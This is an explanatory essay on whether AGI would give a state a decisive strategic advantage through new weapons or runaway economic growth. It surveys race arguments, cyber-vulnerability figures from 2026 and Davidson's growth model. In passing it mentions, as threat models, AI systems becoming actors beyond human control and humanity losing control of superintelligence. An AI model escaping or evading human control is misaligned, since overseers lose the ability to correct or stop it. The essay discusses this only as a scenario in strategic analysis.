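# Weapons or Economic and Scientific Capacity: How AGI Could Give a State a Decisive Advantage

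## What a decisive advantage is and the routes to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Many strategists, especially in the United States, expect the first state that has it to gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage over its rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against such a race and quotes President Trump's version of the case for it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who accept the slogan disagree about what the winner would gain. Some expect new weapons, others an economy that outgrows everyone else's, and others laboratories and intelligence services that work far faster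 than a rival's. Sceptics doubt that getting AGI first would make much difference.

Authors also mean different things by AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the contributors mostly mean a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to at least match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND collection, uses the term for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability), because people have based claims of a military revolution on all of these. These differences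 matter when comparing forecasts, because a government may learn little about the first year of AGI from a correct claim about superintelligence.

### How large a lead counts as decisive

The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By Bostrom's definition, an actor has one when it holds "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, and that the advantage required depends on the opposition, so a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today.

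Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether an AI has a decisive advantage over a rival may depend on the size of its lead. If capability rises in numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead that an AI at some level would dominate every AI below it, including a rival one level down. If the size of the lead does matter, we can't infer it from who reached AGI first.

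Even a wide gap in wealth or technology may not give a state a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures to secure the political outcome Washington wanted, against opponents weaker by every measure. The missing step is conversion, turning wealth or technology into the power to coerce other states or resist them. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, examined why strong states so often fail to get their way. One explanation is that they use their resources badly. Baldwin favoured the explanation that their resources suit a different contest, like "a great bridge hand" in a game of poker. Money can buy almost any economic good, but no resource is as widely useful for getting political results. A claim about power therefore has to specify who is trying to get whom to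 do what.

Bostrom's definition describes the most extreme advantage, in which the leader can get anyone to do anything. Most strategic fears are narrower. Deterring an attack, forcing a rival to close its AI programme and taking its territory are different tasks, and a lead that is enough for one may be no help with another.

A lead is hardest to convert into a decisive advantage against a state with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker's cities. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines being hard to find as a central part of deterrence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability that such forces create. If that is right, no lead over a nuclear power is decisive in Bostrom's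 sense, whatever its source.

### How a lead grows and spreads

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves many sectors, but only after complementary changes. Factory owners at first simply replaced central mechanical power with electricity, and Pruet and colleagues think AI users may be at a similar stage. Such technologies can also have large, unplanned military effects. For example, instrument makers developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them, because ships could now determine their longitude.

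In this debate, "diffusion" can mean the spread of a technology between states or within one. Diffusion between states, through copying, trade or espionage, shrinks the leader's advantage. But the leader only gains an advantage by spreading the technology through its own economy and armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a diner at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Whether slow diffusion helps or hurts the leader therefore depends on which kind is meant.

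In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on a version that needs only better software, since a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Part of this loop already exists. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development work that AI did autonomously, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

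Whether the loop accelerates depends on a quantity that researchers call the returns to research effort, or *r*. It compares the growth in research labour that better AI supplies with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. After full automation:

- if *r* is below 1, the difficulty wins and progress fades;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

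Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck. Computing power could be such a bottleneck. The evidence is mixed on whether useful experiments need proportionally more of it as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion is not possible.

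### Origin, instrument and timing

The claim that a decisive advantage "runs through" weapons or the economy can be about where the advantage originates (in research, industry or arms), which of these arrives first, or which instrument makes a rival yield.

The leading state could use force, the threat of force, wealth that it can offer or withhold, or other states' dependence on what it makes. National power is usually understood this broadly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, counts diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments as parts of it.

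Authors who agree on where a decisive advantage comes from can disagree about how a state would use it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that the main threat in an AI arms race seemed to come from research. A state with a few months of sole access to advanced AI might start an intelligence explosion and leave its rivals many technological generations behind. Applying AI to warfare seemed to them a lesser threat, because a state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They still described a military use for the research lead, which they thought might be large enough to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

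MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also start from accelerated research, and they list military seizures of power among the dangers. But they also describe a separate economic route, in which the countries or companies at the frontier turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping international regulation. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes the economic route further. In its scenario, a country with a lead in AI invests its output in more AI and robot labour, which produce more output, so the feedback runs through the whole economy. The country might reach a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively towards anyone. The essay sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, which is an important limitation.

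The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised that problem in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so an economically dominant firm seemed more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. The point is weaker for states because they have armies, but a state's wealth can still be decisive only if the state can protect it.

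Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. A cyber weapon might then appear while the leader's economy still looked ordinary. An industrial lead takes longer because it requires building factories, and the delay gives rivals time to copy the leader or arm themselves. If the leader developed a weapon early that could disarm a rival, it might not need to wait for economic growth.

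### The chain from AGI to coercion

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning behind the race as a sequence: AGI automates most labour, large groups of AGI systems speed up technological progress and economic growth, and technological and economic superiority leads to military superiority. The sequence has four steps once the economic alternative is added.

1. From AGI to research. The state sets many copies of its system to work on AI itself and then on other sciences.
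2. From research to industry. Firms turn designs into chips, robots, power plants and goods. Experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation can all slow this down.
3. From industry to arms or wealth. The state spends its larger output on weapons, or builds up wealth and makes other countries depend on its products.
4. From arms or wealth to coercion. The state makes its rivals yield, which is the problem of conversion.

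Some routes to a decisive advantage require little industry. A state could go from research to using a cyber weapon with hardly any manufacturing, but missile defence would probably require it to build interceptors in great numbers.

Views differ on which step, from research through adoption and industry to arms, would give a state a decisive advantage. Some expect it to come from new weapons, with a single capability that disarms or overwhelms a rival. Others expect it to come from economic growth, as the leader's output grows far larger than everyone else's. A third group stresses research and intelligence, which would let the leader make discoveries and understand its rival's situation faster than the rival can respond. A fourth stresses adoption, and expects the state that spreads AI most widely through its own economy and forces to overtake the state that merely had it first.

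Many accounts combine the military and economic routes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three views. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor with superintelligence gains overwhelming power, the "extinction doctrine" that humanity loses control of superintelligence, and the "replacement doctrine" that AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. The paper defines the dominant position as both military and economic. The capabilities it lists as leading to that position include bioweapons, drone swarms and cyberattacks on retaliatory forces, as well as the automation of key industries, which would allow an explosion in production.

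The last of these, an automated industry, differs from the others because it is not a weapon, and its effect on the balance of power depends on what the state makes with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essays Amadori and colleagues draw on heavily, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In that case, the advantage comes from industry but is exercised through force. Forethought's growing economy has a similar origin but needs no strike, and it fits badly in the taxonomy. It would overturn the geopolitical order, which rules out the replacement doctrine, but it lacks the disabling attack, or threat of one, that usually completes the dominance doctrine. The taxonomy serves its purpose of comparing how much people expect AI to change, but it cannot show whether weapons or production would be decisive.

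*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists a sudden "wonder weapon" and a broader shift in the instruments of national power as separate problems.

### What depends on the answer

What a government AGI programme should build depends on where a decisive advantage would come from. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly stop at the advice to reach powerful AI before rivals do. If the advantage would come from weapons, the programme should look for specific military applications and test them with the people who would operate them. If it would come from economic growth, the programme should spend on electricity, robots and chip factories. If it would come from research, the scarce input may be computing power, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that strategic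 advantage may come to depend less on highly trained people and more on abundant, energy-efficient computing. If it would come from adoption, a crash programme to build frontier AI could be the wrong project.

The answer also affects whether a civilian programme would reassure rivals. A promise to build no AI weapons would do a lot to reassure a rival who fears AI weapons, but much less to reassure one who fears what Shulman and Armstrong described, since the same data centre could be used to design medicines this year and submarine sensors the next. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country which went quiet in order to put fusion power on the grid could "own the economy of the world". Rivals would see that the country had gone quiet but not know why. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike might make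 states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

Arms control faces the same difficulty. If the danger comes from particular weapons, states can try to limit them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. Such standards would not address a danger that comes from research or industrial capacity, which would require limits on computing power or the pace of development. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, doubts that outside observation alone could show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes. He suggests making states and companies account for how they use most of it, so that little is left unexplained. That would be a far more intrusive agreement than a ban on a class of weapons, and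 it would restrict the uses of AI that governments most want.

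## The view that new weapons would decide

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, makes the best-known military case for reaching advanced AI first. The case is about superintelligence, and AGI matters mainly as the starting point of an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks a state that fell behind in superintelligence would face a rival that was improving every kind of weapon at once, so it could not make up for the gap with other strengths the way a state behind only in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can.

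### From faster research to better weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human, working day and night, some of them on weapons. He asks readers to picture the military advances of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth and precision weapons, arriving in less than a decade.

At that pace, each year brings more than ten years' worth of progress, so a lead of two or three years over a rival becomes a lead of more than twenty or thirty years in weapons. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a gap of that size can do. He also suggests that a one-year lead might be enough. At a tenfold speed-up, though, one year brings only ten years of progress, so a one-year lead would be enough only if research were faster or a smaller gap in weapons were decisive.

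Aschenbrenner expects that once robots can do factory work, the leader will outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them, with billions of drones alongside the missile interceptors. He thinks the combined advantage would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Fearon doubts that it would.

If the intelligence explosion is fast, a much shorter lead might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before the state had deployed them widely, for instance if they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking.

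The step from research to forces in the field looks like the weakest in the argument. An army has to test a new weapon, build it in quantity and learn to use it, and clever software speeds up some of that work much more than the rest. Aschenbrenner's compressed century includes tank armies and fleets of supersonic fighters, so it assumes that factories speed up about as much as laboratories. Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow things down and that nobody knows the limits of science, but argues that a decisive lead doesn't require godlike inventions, since the coalition that beat Iraq had none.

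### The Gulf War as precedent

In February 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. Aschenbrenner gives the losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, and 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. The coalition figures match the usual counts, although only 147 of the 292 died from enemy action.

Aschenbrenner's claim that the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers is only partly right. Iraq did have more tanks (about 5,500 against 3,100) and more artillery (about 3,000 pieces against 2,200). But the coalition had more than twice as many aircraft, and it sent roughly 650,000 troops into the ground offensive against some 500,000 Iraqis. The coalition had also bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the offensive, and many of them surrendered when it began.

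The technology gap of 20 to 30 years between the coalition and Iraq is Aschenbrenner's own estimate. He lists what the coalition had and Iraq lacked, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, but does not explain how he converted these differences into years. This is a problem for his argument, because he relies on the size of the gap to argue that a lead of a few years in superintelligence would be decisive.

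Technology may not be the right explanation for the result. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle rejected the two standard accounts of the war, one crediting coalition technology and the other Iraqi weaknesses such as low morale, poor training and inferior numbers in the theatre. He argued instead that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects, an explanation restated in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Ashbrook's *Transformation*, which discusses Biddle's later book on military power, puts more weight on skill and describes the technology as mainly a means of exploiting Iraqi failings.

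If Biddle is right, the same equipment would have achieved much less against a competent army. A government hoping to repeat 1991 would need a rival that is behind in technology and also fights badly, and it's far from clear that China or Russia would fight badly. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would also improve planning and training, and so widen the gap in skill. That may be true, but it is a new claim that the Gulf War doesn't support.

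Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's aim was limited to getting it out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years.

### Candidate weapons

RAND's treatment of the subject is more cautious. Mitre drew the Senate testimony from a paper with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, and it sets out five problems that AGI might create for national security:

1. A wonder weapon might suddenly give its first owner a decisive edge.
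2. AGI might shift the instruments of national power more broadly, for example by favouring forces that find over forces that hide.
3. It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems might become actors in their own right, beyond human control.
5. The race for AGI might itself make the world less stable, whatever the technology turns out to do.

Only the first of these is a claim that a single weapon could be decisive. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate by cyber means. The enemy would still have its missiles, ships and troops, so the effects Mitre expects are limited. Such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions, spread to others and speed up the race. To show how abruptly the problem might arise, Mitre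 asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company, gives a longer list of possible superweapons and sorts them by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still be deterred by their nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", those weapons would no longer deter it, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

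| Candidate | What it would do to a rival | Rival's nuclear deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon against infrastructure | Destroy critical services suddenly and comprehensively | Survives |
| New electromagnetic-pulse devices | Disable electronics | Survives |
| Next-generation drones | Overwhelm conventional forces | Survives |
| "Transparent ocean" | Reveal where its missile submarines are | At risk |
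| Tracking of mobile launchers | Reveal where its land-based missiles are | At risk |
| "Fog of war machine" | Deceive it about what is happening and what the leader intends | Possibly at risk |
| Missile defence | Stop its retaliatory strike | At risk |

Hendrycks and colleagues add a last category for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. They do not estimate how likely any of the candidates is or how soon it might appear, so the list gives little idea of how much to worry. A state with the weapons in the first three rows might win a regional war quickly, but it could not dictate terms to a nuclear power.

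More importantly, *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation. Rivals usually develop a countermeasure to a new weapon, but if the leader could produce its next weapon before that countermeasure was ready, they might never catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they recommend a very different policy from Aschenbrenner's, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence.

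### What a decisive military advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose a race to superintelligence, but for the sake of argument they grant its advocates the claim that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They then work out what that claim assumes:

- Military capability has to rise extremely fast or in a single jump.
- Rivals must be unable to stop the project, by force or by threats, before the jump happens.
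- The new capability has to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

The first condition follows because military advantage is relative. If superintelligence improved a state's forces gradually, other states would have time to start their own projects and keep rough parity. A gradual rise could still end in a decisive advantage if nobody else started a project or intervened, but Katzke and Futerman think that unlikely. They conclude that the case for racing holds only if superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once. They don't think the argument works for AGI, which might give the advantage to whichever state spread it through its economy, or for a technology that spread as slowly as those of the Industrial Revolution.

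Few candidates seem likely to meet all three conditions. Rivals would notice a build-up of interceptors for missile defence, or of sensors across an ocean, and might act before it was finished. A cyberattack could come without warning, but its reach is more doubtful than that of any other candidate. The strongest version of the weapons view therefore relies either on a cyberattack that does far more than any so far, or on an industrial build-up so fast that rivals who see it still cannot react in time.

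People who hold this view can accept that AI would also make the leader rich. Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of percent a year, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country's stock of advanced AI chips may come to define its economic power. But they could still expect a weapon to decide the contest first. An economy growing at 30% a year takes a little over two and a half years to double, and the leader would need several doublings to become many times larger than a rival that started at a similar size. By contrast, the decisive capability arrives within months in Aschenbrenner's fastest scenario.

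The atomic bomb is a precedent for that order of events. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP. The project produced a weapon in 1945, more than a decade before nuclear power stations supplied electricity commercially. An economist watching output would have seen nothing unusual. National accounts would probably record an AI weapons programme only as spending on data centres and staff. A government could therefore learn very little from growth figures about whether its rival was close to a new weapon.

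### The evidence from cyber in 2026

Cyber operations are the closest existing example, because AI has already changed how people find software flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the organisations that number these flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

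The same skill is useful for attack. Claessens (2026), in *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*, describes how OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and took complete control of the system. OpenAI also prepared fixes and has sent several hundred of them to the Linux developers for review.

Actual attacks have grown about as fast as the number of flaws, or more slowly. By VulnCheck's count, attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *100.000 CVEs* that a steady share of a doubled total still means more exploited flaws. Attackers have also become quicker, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

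Researchers at Cisco Talos also found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37%. They expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They think the rise comes from attackers quickly turning selected high-risk flaws into weapons, and that AI may be helping attackers most with flaws that already have a fix (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

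Software flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and open-source developers a powerful model to search critical software for flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings in open-source code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the preceding two months.

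VulnCheck sells security products and is openly critical of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a more favourable count of 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, which is still only about one in eight.

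### Whether a cyberattack could disarm a rival

A disarming cyberattack would have to disable nearly all of the rival's means of retaliation at nearly the same time. The attacker would also need to be confident beforehand that it would work, because a failed attempt could start a war. The number of flaws in commercial software is a poor guide to whether anyone could carry out such an attack.

An attacker who is very likely to disable any one of a rival's systems may still fail to disable them all. Suppose the rival could retaliate through any of 100 separate systems and the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of disabling all 100. The odds improve if many of the systems share a flaw, so strategists have reason to care about flaws found in software as widely used as Linux. But armed forces can isolate important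 systems or run different software on them, and an attacker may not know where they have done so.

The low share of exploited flaws is not very reassuring either, because VulnCheck's catalogue covers only attacks that somebody has noticed, and a state saving flaws for a surprise attack would avoid using them. A better reason for doubt is that other people may find the same flaws. Anthropic had marked 2 findings in its ledger as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover and repair the flaw. A secret stockpile should lose value in the same way if the rival searches its own systems with comparable tools.

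A leader with much better AI than anyone else would have less to fear from this. The rival's defenders might never find the flaws the leader was keeping secret, and at the present rate of repair they would struggle to fix the ones they did find. The figures for 2026 support the claim that AI can find weaknesses much faster than the people responsible can repair them. Mitre's wonder weapon would require that and much more. The figures cannot settle whether a leader with far better AI could disarm a major power, because both attackers and defenders have had capable models this year.

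### How rivals would respond

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that cyber operations are where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use the cyber capabilities it has. Armed forces already protect critical systems against human hackers, in some cases by physically isolating those systems from outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that.

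More broadly, Weisiger distinguishes better decisions from faster ones. Better decisions help less than one might expect, because an enemy can make itself unpredictable. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will lose only a third of the rounds on average, however brilliant the opponent. Commanders can get some of the same protection by varying what they do. They also disperse their troops, hide them, and give up ground to gain time, so that even the best route through a prepared defence still involves heavy losses.

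Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The German plan worked, but if the French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might identify the best available plan, but it would still be risky. Weisiger adds that a newly deployed military AGI might have blind spots, as current systems do, and that a motivated enemy would look for them.

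Speed is the more serious possibility. Weisiger accepts that an AGI directing drone swarms could fight in ways that people cannot, but replies that enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered the spread of drones with jamming and netting. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target, and it would not survive long against a capable enemy. Weisiger therefore expects AGI to widen the gap between modern and unprepared armies further, but to bring a smaller gain over an advanced military that lacks it. Occupying territory might become harder, since people who suspect that AI wrote the victor's messages could resist more stubbornly.

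Those who think new weapons would decide have a fairly good answer to the argument about unpredictability. Acting at random protects an army against an opponent who guesses well, but much less against one who can see what it is doing. If a state moves its launchers around at random but the attacker can locate all of them, the randomness doesn't protect them. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and Weisiger concedes that the usual advantages of a prepared defence might no longer hold on a fully transparent battlefield.

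Whether an enemy could adapt to new weapons depends on how fast each side innovates. The two sides in Ukraine have been innovating at roughly similar speeds. If one of them had Aschenbrenner's tenfold research advantage, a countermeasure that took the other side a year to develop would face weapons ten years more advanced than those it was designed to stop. But the leader would still have to manufacture those weapons and replace the ones the enemy destroyed. Weisiger treats the rate of resupply as a limit on what any AGI-equipped army could do. In a long war between capable opponents, the leader could use its research lead only as fast as its factories could produce new drones and sensors.

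## The view that economic growth would decide

On the economic view, the advantage would come from those factories. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the fullest case for this view in the essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He calls the essay speculative, and it assumes that AI can automate physical labour as well as cognitive work, which is more than the usual definition of AGI requires.

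### How a lead could widen

In recent history, national economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. For example, if the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI would change this. Once a country could reinvest its output in AI and robot labour, growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so a country that started ahead would also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

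Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. For a leader A and a follower B, the ratio of their outputs is:

A(t) / B(t) = (A₀ / B₀) × (1 − kB₀t) / (1 − kA₀t)

Because A₀ is larger than B₀, the term 1 − kA₀t shrinks faster than the term above it, and the ratio rises. If k is 0.01 and the two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they develop like this:

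| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The follower reaches the leader's starting output of 2 in year 50 and stays exactly 50 years behind. The gap in output widens because the amount the leader grows in 50 years keeps increasing. Davidson gives a less extreme example in a footnote. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it will still be 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years. Those 14 years will then contain seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

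In the table's example, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25) and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy could do this, since energy and materials are finite and even the best robots would need some time to build copies of themselves. Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits. The equation can therefore describe only the acceleration before that point, and the leader's final share depends on how fast growth becomes by then. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and finds it plausible that the best possible technology could double output in weeks.

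### Trade and supplies

The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade with each other. If they trade extensively, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can exclude the rest without risking being outgrown.

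Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift the United States past that threshold. The argument draws an analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. An American share of 25% can't rise eightfold, so Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving the United States about 73% of world output, which the essay rounds to 70%. The same calculation would raise China's share from 20% to two thirds.

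The arithmetic is correct, but Britain's rise is a loose analogy because it took four centuries, began long before the Industrial Revolution and started from a tiny share of world output. Still, the United States would need much less than an eightfold gain. It would produce more than half of world output if its economy tripled in size relative to the rest of the world's.

A bloc of countries might not need to increase its share of world output to hold a majority. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5%. The list leaves out some likely partners, such as South Korea, but the majority is so small that the bloc could lose it if some members preferred to keep trading with China.

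The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers around the world. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

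This reply works only if both sides lose about the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and loses two thirds of its production, while the other countries, which still have ASML, lose only one third of theirs. The leader's share would then fall to about 43%, below the threshold. A country that led in AI but imported its chipmaking machines would have to replace its foreign suppliers before cutting ties with them.

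### Copying and exclusion

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to invent, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that answers improved as the model used more computing power, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a model they have paid to use, and buyers of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

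AI companies already treat such copying as a strategic problem. Anthropic has called on American policymakers to tighten export controls on chips and to disrupt "distillation attacks", in which Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of American models. In the company's scenario where policymakers don't act, Chinese firms catch up with the frontier and might overtake it. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such measures, but its worry fits Davidson's argument that a lead won't last unless somebody protects it.

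Protecting a technological lead would mean forbidding sales that make the leading country richer. If an American firm sells an AI service to a German manufacturer, both firms profit, but other German firms also learn something about the technology without paying for it. Davidson expects such sales to be enormously profitable, since American AI would supply the thinking and most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI would tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would build on those.

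Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading to other countries. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian rivals. None of this requires force, although the excluded countries might well regard it as hostile.

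The last objection is that exclusion sets a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this might refuse to take part. Davidson's main replies are that a common ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. The second reply seems stronger. In the bloc of American allies described above, the United States would have almost half the output, so it could leave with any one partner and outgrow the others. Those allies would need to trust Washington a great deal to help build the bloc.

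### Whether copying could keep up

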